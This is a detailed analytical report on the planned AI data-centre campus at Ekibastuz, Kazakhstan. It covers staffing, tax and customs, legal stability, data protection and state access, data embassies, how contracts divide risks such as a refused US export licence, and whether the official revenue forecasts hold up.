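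Other programmes are larger but less relevant. Kazakhtelecom trained 21,000 employees in 2025, 6,100 of them in AI and big data, according to Zakon.kz. The total of 133,000 hours averages just over six hours per person, which is enough to introduce a subject but not to teach someone to repair a coolant leak. The Foundry School, a Stanford University programme for Pax Silica countries, is for engineers, entrepreneurs and technology leaders, according to Qazinform. Firebird Labs Kazakhstan will give start-ups and researchers access to computing, Kazpravda.kz reports. These programmes may create customers for the Valley but few of the staff who will run it.

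Foreign specialists will have to fill the gap in the first year or two. Firebird could send experienced technicians from Hrazdan to start up the Kazakh halls and train their replacements, because Armenia and Kazakhstan both belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, whose citizens can work in any member state without a work permit. Russians and Belarusians can also work in Kazakhstan on these terms, but their access to the chips could cause problems under the US licence. Engineers from elsewhere generally need a permit that the employer obtains within a national quota, although companies registered with the Astana Hub technology park have easier terms. The suppliers' engineers should apply early, since one missing specialist can delay the start of a cooling system.

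Remote operation reduces the number of people who must live in Ekibastuz. Engineers in Almaty, Yerevan or California can monitor the machines, assign jobs and change network settings, but they need a separate control link that keeps working when the main fibre fails. They can't make physical repairs, such as tightening a leaking joint, so a site with 45,000 chips still needs skilled technicians on every shift.

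Recruiting staff is harder than it looks from the numbers. The city is shrinking, and a young engineer with a family will ask about schools, hospitals and a job for their partner. Cutler considers it an open question whether the country's AI projects and training schemes can expand fast enough, and on competitive enough terms, to keep specialists from leaving for better-paid jobs. AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev wants investors to support education and social projects, which could make the city more attractive, but in November these were still ideas.

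Higher pay can solve much of this. Paying 250 people $30,000 a year, well over twice the average Kazakh wage, would cost $7.5 million. An idle first phase loses about $2.7 million a day, so the annual payroll costs less than three days of downtime. Operators can also rotate staff, as Kazakhstan's oilfields and mines do, with two weeks on site and two at home. Rotation opens the jobs to people from Astana and Almaty who would not move to Ekibastuz. The city would benefit less, because it would house the workers but not their families.

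### Early signs of trouble

Most of these problems show up months before a building fails to open. The dates below are for the first building, due in June 2027.

| Element | Warning sign | When to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling | The supplier won't guarantee a water temperature for a 40°C day | Before installation starts in January |
| Dust and corrosion | Nobody has measured the air at the site | Before the first racks arrive |
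| Water | The operator has no allocation or has not started the canal intake | By early spring |
| Network | Officials quote a latency without naming the other end, or have no contract for capacity beyond Azerbaijan | Before a customer signs |
| Construction | The first building has no roof and walls, so crews can't install equipment indoors | January |
| Technicians | The operator has not hired its shift managers | December 2026, so that they can take part in the tests |
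| Retention | Trained staff leave within a year, or the same foreign engineers keep extending their stay | From mid-2027 |

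## Host-country law, contracts and finance

A tenant at Ekibastuz may sign a lease of 10 to 20 years with a landlord controlled by the Kazakh state, and the American chips in the building will need replacing after four or five years. Kazakhstan offers investors generous terms, but some of the most important ones are still in draft.

### Land, tax and customs

The tenant's rights to the land depend on how it enters the project. KT-Telecom's *AI HUB / Data Center Valley (Kazakhstan, Ekibastuz)* describes three models: space in a finished building, a serviced plot where the tenant builds up to 300 megawatts itself, or a building that KT-Telecom designs to order and leases out. Only the second gives the tenant direct rights in land. In the others, the tenant relies on KT-Telecom's title, so its lawyers should check the register first. KT-Telecom advertises about 1,500 hectares, far more than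 the regional government had allocated by July. Foreign companies can own land under buildings in most of Kazakhstan but can't own farmland, so the plot's official category also matters. Because the site is in a coal basin, the tenant may also want to check who holds the mining rights beneath it.

KT-Telecom promises 0% corporate income tax, property tax and land tax. Kazakhstan's normal corporate rate is 20%, but an American owner would keep only part of the saving because the United States taxes much of American groups' lightly taxed foreign profit at about 12.6%. More than half of the corporate tax Kazakhstan gives up could therefore go to the US Treasury.

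The list leaves out value-added tax, which Kazakhstan raised from 12% to 16% in January 2026. On $4 billion of chips and servers, VAT would be $640 million, due at import unless an exemption or a free customs zone applies. Whether Firebird could recover the tax depends on how the tax office treats computing sold abroad. Even if it were refunded in full after a year, financing it at 10% interest would cost about $64 million, more than twice the first phase's annual electricity bill. Uzbekistan's package explicitly exempts such imports. Customs duty matters less because the Eurasian Economic Union generally charges none on servers.

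### How long the terms will last

According to KT-Telecom, the project operates under an investment agreement with the government that includes "stability of regulatory conditions". When Kazakhstan introduced such agreements in 2021, it could promise up to 25 years of stable legislation. A tenant such as Firebird needs to know whether it is a party to the agreement or whether the promise covers only KT-Telecom. In the second case, the government could impose a new tax on Firebird's computing without breaching the agreement.

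Cryptocurrency miners are the precedent. Cheap power drew them to Kazakhstan in 2021, and one company ran a 180-megawatt site at Ekibastuz itself. In January 2022, during a power shortage, the grid operator cut them off. The government also introduced a levy of 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour on their electricity and later raised it to as much as 25 tenge for some miners. For a 125-megawatt AI cluster, 25 tenge would come to about $60 million a year, a heavy but bearable expense. A month without power would cost more than that in idle chips, so priority during a shortage matters more to a tenant than the tax holiday. The government has more reason to protect the Valley than it had to protect the miners, because it has staked public money and the president's reputation on it.

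Kazakhstan has created a much stronger legal regime for Alatau, a planned city near Almaty, but it doesn't apply to Ekibastuz, about 900 kilometres to the north. Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan Introduces Special Legal Regime for Alatau City* (2026) describes a constitutional law that prevails over ordinary laws, including the Tax Code. The law allows tax incentives for up to 30 years, guarantees a stable tax regime for 10 years and sends investment disputes to a specialised court. Companies must be licensed as Alatau residents, and the incentives don't cover business moved there artificially to avoid tax elsewhere in Kazakhstan. Firebird therefore couldn't get the same protection by opening an office in Alatau.

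Although the Alatau regime is better in some respects, it generally caps tax benefits at 10% of a project's value. For a $5 billion project, the cap would be $500 million, which is less than an exemption from import VAT alone would be worth.

### Expropriation, treaties and courts

An investment treaty between the United States and Kazakhstan has been in force since 1994. It lets an American investor take the Kazakh government to international arbitration over expropriation or unfair treatment without first going through Kazakh courts. Firebird could probably use it for its Kazakh subsidiary. The treaty leaves each government free to protect its essential security interests, which Kazakhstan might invoke if it cut power to the site in an emergency. The treaty gives Firebird no claim against the US government if BIS revokes the export licence.

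Investors who win a case can also wait years to be paid. The Moldovan investors Anatolie and Gabriel Stati won an award of about $500 million against Kazakhstan in 2013 over oil and gas assets, and pursued the country's assets in several courts until they settled in 2024. In that time, a cluster would have gone through two generations of chips. Outright seizure is unlikely, though, because a government that took the chips would lose the supplier and most of the customers.

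Disputes with KT-Telecom over rent or late construction are more likely. The best venue for them is probably the Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC), a special legal zone with its own commercial court and arbitration centre. The court's judges come from England and other common-law countries and apply rules modelled on English law, and companies registered elsewhere can choose the court in their contract. KT-Telecom's assets are in Kazakhstan, where the authorities enforce the court's judgments, so a tenant doesn't need to get a foreign ruling recognised first. If the parties prefer arbitration elsewhere, Firebird should get written proof that KT-Telecom has authority to agree to it, because Kazakh law often requires state-controlled companies to obtain official consent.

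### Data protection and access by the state

Kazakhstan's personal data law requires companies to store personal data inside the country. AmCham Kazakhstan's *Data Localization Requirements and Proposed Amendments* (2026) argues that the rule fails to distinguish sensitive data, which should stay, from data that companies could safely process abroad. AmCham represents Google, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies that want to sell cloud services from foreign data centres, so it has a commercial interest in looser rules. The storage requirement is no obstacle for a customer that sends data to Ekibastuz, but it is less clear whether the customer may send copies and results back out of the country.

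Kazakhstan's data protection rules changed repeatedly in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026) reports a wider definition of personal data from 11 July and a new registry of organisations that collect or process it. Stricter security rules followed on 12 July and further amendments on 25 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan New Amendments to Personal Data Legislation* (2026). Before moving any data, a foreign tenant should find out whether it has to register.

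Access by the security services will worry customers more. AmCham says digital companies in Kazakhstan can be required to use a single national backbone, install local security certificates and surveillance equipment, and give the security services access. In 2019 and 2020 the authorities told internet users in the capital to install a government certificate that would have let them read encrypted traffic, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it in their browsers.

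A draft presidential decree would lift these obligations for foreign-owned companies in the Valley if they don't serve users in Kazakhstan. In May AmCham warned that the plan would require changes to several laws. Kazakhtelecom has already promised to keep the security services from accessing tenants' data, but its promise can't override the law.

The condition also conflicts with officials' aim of having Kazakh start-ups and researchers benefit from Firebird's computing. If Firebird served them from the same halls, it might lose the exemption for everyone. It could keep local users on separate machines or serve them from Astana.

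For European customers, this draft matters more than any tax break. The European Union has not recognised Kazakhstan's data protection as adequate, so a European company that sends personal data there must use special contract terms and assess whether local surveillance law undermines them. As long as the law allows the access that AmCham describes, many companies' lawyers will advise against such transfers. Work without personal data, such as generating synthetic training data, avoids the problem.

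### The Digital Code and the AI law

Kazakhstan's Digital Code, in force since July 2026, recognises data centres as infrastructure that private companies may own. The English text of the *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (Adilet, 2026) permits the state to suspend a digital object or restrict access to it only under a law, and only as far as necessary to protect the constitutional order, public order, rights, health or morality. These grounds are broad, and Kazakhstan shut down its internet in January 2022.

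The Code is stricter for "critical digital objects", whose failure would seriously harm the economy, banking, communications or security. The cybersecurity authority decides which objects to list. An amending law of June 2026 also allows unscheduled inspections when national security officers report cybersecurity violations at these objects. A cluster that serves only foreign chatbots might stay off the list, but one that runs a Kazakh bank's systems probably wouldn't.

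One article prohibits pledging a "national digital object" as collateral unless a law expressly allows it. The category covers only state-owned objects that a law designates as such. But KT-Telecom belongs to a state-controlled group, so a bank that wants a mortgage on KT-Telecom's buildings should get confirmation that they will never be designated.

The AI law, in force since January 2026, mainly affects companies that build or use AI systems. Mondaq's *The Year of Digitalisation and AI in Kazakhstan* summarises their duties as protecting data and confidentiality and keeping systems secure and reliable. Firebird would have few extra duties if it only rented out machines, and more if it offered its own models. GRATA International's *Digital Compliance 2026* finds systemic inconsistencies among the AI law, the personal data law and the Digital Code. The Code prevails over other laws on digital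 matters, which in principle settles some of the conflicts, but courts and regulators have had little time to show how they will apply it.

### What a data embassy protects

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another state under its own legal control. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of essential government databases, such as its population and land registers, in a Luxembourg government data centre, so that the state could keep functioning if an attack or invasion disabled the originals. Luxembourg supplies the building, power and security, but its officials may not enter the Estonian area or seize the servers without Estonia's consent.

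Kazakhstan is considering two versions, the first of which resembles Estonia's. A draft policy would let foreign states store data in Kazakhstan "while preserving their full legal sovereignty", according to *Olzhas Bektenov Reviews Progress of Data Center Valley Project in Pavlodar Region* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan). The government hasn't said that this data would be stored at Ekibastuz, according to *Kazakhstan Sets June 2027 Launch for First Data Center Valley Facility* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026).

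In October, AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev described a more ambitious version, in which large technology companies could operate "under a separate international legal framework" (Trend, *Kazakhstan plans data embassy regime to attract global tech giants*, 2026). This would be much harder to arrange. Estonia could sign a treaty with Luxembourg because it is a state, but Amazon can't sign one with Kazakhstan. Either the company's home government would have to sign, or Kazakhstan would have to grant the immunity in its own law, which a later parliament could repeal.

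Even a perfect data embassy wouldn't settle who controls the chips. Estonia's servers serve Estonia alone, while a customer at Ekibastuz would keep its data on chips that belong to Firebird. Kazakhstan can promise not to search those chips, but three other kinds of control would remain:

- BIS could still restrict who uses the chips and stop the supply of new ones.
- American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are, so a warrant served on Firebird in the United States might reach the data.
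- Whoever supplies the electricity can stop the machines without reading a single file.

Immunity could even make a US licence harder to get, because BIS may want to inspect the chips and learn who uses them, and a restricted customer would be easier to hide in an area that no outsider may enter. Any data embassy agreement for these halls should therefore allow inspections of the hardware and the customer list, but not of the data.

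### Who bears which risk

The project depends on four contracts of different lengths. An anchor customer, the large client whose commitment makes the project financeable, will rarely commit for longer than one generation of chips lasts, but the lease lasts longer. In year six, Firebird could still owe rent on a building without having current chips or a customer for it. It should ask for the right to end the lease, for a fee, at the end of each chip generation.

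Suppose Kazakhtelecom wants to earn 15% a year on its $1 billion. Firebird's rent for 125 megawatts would then be $150 million a year, or $100 per kilowatt per month. Under a ten-year take-or-pay contract, Firebird would owe $1.5 billion even if the halls stood empty.

The table shows a reasonable division of the risks. The published terms don't reveal what the parties have agreed.

| Contract | Ordinary risks | If BIS refuses the licence | If BIS withdraws it later |
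| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power supply | The plant pays for failing to deliver, the buyer for power it reserves and doesn't use | The reservation ends for a small fee | The buyer may reduce the reserved amount or resell the power |
| Building lease | The landlord pays for late construction, the tenant for empty space | The tenant may leave after paying a capped share of the fitting-out costs | Rent falls in line with the chips that may still run |
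| Chip purchase or lease | The supplier bears loss before delivery, the buyer or lessee afterwards | The order ends and the supplier returns the deposit | Undelivered chips drop out of the order; payments on delivered ones continue |
| Anchor customer | The operator pays for late or faulty capacity, the customer for capacity it leaves idle | The customer owes nothing and gets its prepayments back | The customer pays for what still runs and may leave if too little does |

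The contracts also have to define what counts as a refusal, because BIS can return an application without a decision, leave it pending for months or approve it with conditions that exclude the main customer. The contracts should treat each of these as a refusal once an agreed date has passed.

If a licence is withdrawn, who pays should depend on the cause. Standard clauses on government action often excuse everyone, even a party whose own conduct led to the withdrawal. A customer that secretly let a Russian company use its chips should pay for the consequences, and so should Firebird if it skipped its checks. If Washington acted because of Kazakhstan's foreign policy, Kazakhtelecom, the state-controlled landlord, is the fairest party to bear the loss, since no tenant could have prevented it. Kazakhtelecom will resist this, but a government confident of its relations with Washington should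 expect the promise to cost it little.

Leasing the chips would shift part of the risk to a finance company, which would have to recover them if Firebird defaulted. Sending them to Malaysia or the Gulf could then require a new US licence, while returning them to the United States normally would not. A cautious finance company would therefore value the chips at what an American buyer would pay, minus the cost of dismantling and shipping them.

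Customers can secure the right to cancel computing capacity that arrives late. Microsoft has this right under a five-year contract worth at least $17.4 billion that it signed with the cloud company Nebius in September 2025. A similar contract would help Firebird borrow, but it would also expose Firebird's income to every delay in Kazakhtelecom's construction. Firebird therefore needs the landlord to pay for delays based on lost computing revenue, which is several times the rent.

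### Testing the $3 billion

The official forecast of $3 billion a year from 100,000 chips requires about $3.40 per chip-hour if every hour is sold. The table shows how that price rises if customers pay for only 60% of the hours, or if Firebird has only the 45,000 chips it may currently import:

| | Every hour sold | 60% of hours sold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 chips | $3.42 | $5.71 |
| 45,000 chips | $7.61 | $12.68 |

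In early 2026, specialist cloud companies listed Nvidia Blackwell chips at roughly $4–6 an hour, while large customers on multi-year contracts paid nearer $3. These figures are rough, and scarce supply can raise them quickly. The official forecast is therefore plausible if a few large customers reserve all 100,000 chips at a good price. If Firebird instead rents chips by the hour and sells 60% of the available hours, it would have to charge close to the top of the range for a new site with an unproven network. The forecast is out of reach in either case with only 45,000 chips, which would earn $1.35 billion a year at $3.42 an hour.

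A site's revenue depends on the share of hours that customers pay for, so with take-or-pay contracts it can earn its full revenue even if its chips are busy only 60% of the time.

Trend compared $3 billion of annual revenue with $10 billion of investment and estimated that the investment would pay back in roughly three to four years. But revenue isn't profit, and the chips lose most of their value over about the same period. The estimate below uses $4 billion of equipment for 45,000 chips, interest of 10% on the average outstanding balance, the $100 rent and electricity at 2.5 cents.

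| Cost per chip-hour | Chips last five years | Chips last four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | $2.03 | $2.54 |
| Interest | $0.51 | $0.51 |
| Building | $0.38 | $0.38 |
| Electricity | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Total | $3.01 | $3.52 |

If Firebird sold every hour at $3.42, it would make about 40 cents an hour over a five-year life and lose 10 cents an hour over a four-year one, before paying for staff, repairs and network links. If customers paid for only 60% of the hours, it would need to charge about $5 an hour to break even over five years.

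Chips can run for longer than five years, but their rental prices fall as better ones come out. Renting an H100 on demand cost about $8 an hour in 2023 and around $2 in late 2025. A five-year contract at $3.42 an hour protects Firebird from such a fall unless the customer goes bankrupt or renegotiates.

The consulting firm KPMG similarly forecasts exports of up to $3.1 billion a year, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Valley project could generate $3.1 billion*. Over 20 years, that would total at most $62 billion, about half of KPMG's $115 billion estimate for investment. The two figures must cover different things, perhaps because the exports include only what Kazakh companies earn. An investor should ask for the model behind them before relying on either.

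### Nvidia's money and Kazakhtelecom's billion

Nvidia sells chips to Firebird and intends to invest in it. The investment helps a young company get chips and credit, and Nvidia knows the business better than most banks do. But orders paid for with a supplier's own money are weak evidence of demand from end users. The telecoms equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to its customers in the late 1990s, and when many of them failed, it lost both the loans and the sales. A lender can guard against this risk by counting only income from customers with no financial tie to Nvidia.

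In Kazakhstan, Nvidia is a supplier and not a financier, according to The Next Web's *Kazakhstan signs a $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird*. If the project failed, Nvidia would lose a customer and perhaps its stake in Firebird, while Kazakhtelecom would be left with a building.

Kazakhtelecom's $1 billion pays for fixed assets designed around one supplier's racks and largely dependent on one tenant. Firebird was founded recently, and its Kazakh subsidiary may own little except chips already pledged to lenders. A 15-year take-or-pay contract with such a company is worth only as much as the guarantee behind it. Kazakhtelecom should insist on a guarantee from the American parent and a bank letter of credit for at least a year's rent.

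The exposure could grow. In September Profit.kz reported that Kazakhtelecom's chairman, Bagdat Mussin, was seeking several billion dollars from bonds on the AIFC exchange, the state-owned Development Bank of Kazakhstan, and Chinese and American institutions. He gave no amounts or dates. Money from the development bank would put more of the risk on taxpayers, while a Chinese lender with rights over the building would raise questions at BIS. The state would also be landlord, lender, regulator and, through GRES-1, power supplier. That helps a tenant while the government supports the project, but leaves the tenant with few independent allies in a dispute.

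Some of the risk may pass to another Kazakh company, Transtelecom, which plans its own data centre at the site. Zhdanov reports that the private company Unit Telecom owns 75% of Transtelecom and the national railway owns 25%. KT-Telecom is one of the sellers. The deal would bring in private money, but it isn't evidence of foreign demand.

### What the developers say about demand

Mussin has answered doubters by saying that the first phase is "fully reserved" and that "firm investment commitments" are in place, Qazinform reported in October. He has also said that Kazakhtelecom will add capacity in line with confirmed demand, so building the full gigawatt need not be speculative. Madiyev points to cheap energy, tax incentives and quick procedures, according to Euronews (2026), and Nvidia's vice-president Rev Lebaredian argues that nothing else can be built without energy.

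Building in stages is a good answer to fears of an empty campus. The reservations are weaker evidence that the campus will fill. Firebird's building makes up more than half of the reserved capacity, but Firebird rents out computing, so use of the building depends on whether it finds customers. In July President Tokayev said that Amazon and G42 had "begun taking their places" in the Valley, but Interfax's *Amazon, G42 begin taking up places in Kazakhstan's planned Data Center Valley* (2026) described the two companies as having shown interest.

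Data centres within Kazakhstan would also compete with each other for foreign customers. The Singaporean company GK Hyperscale plans two with a combined 200 megawatts, and Kazakhstan's Ministry of Digital Development expects at least half of their revenue to come from exports (*Kazakhstan to Build Largest Hyperscale Data Centers*). SuperX is considering a computing park of up to a gigawatt.

Kazakhtelecom could answer most of the doubts without naming its end customers by publishing how many megawatts they have contracted, for how many years, how much they have paid in advance and on what conditions they may leave. Banks will ask for the same information before they lend.
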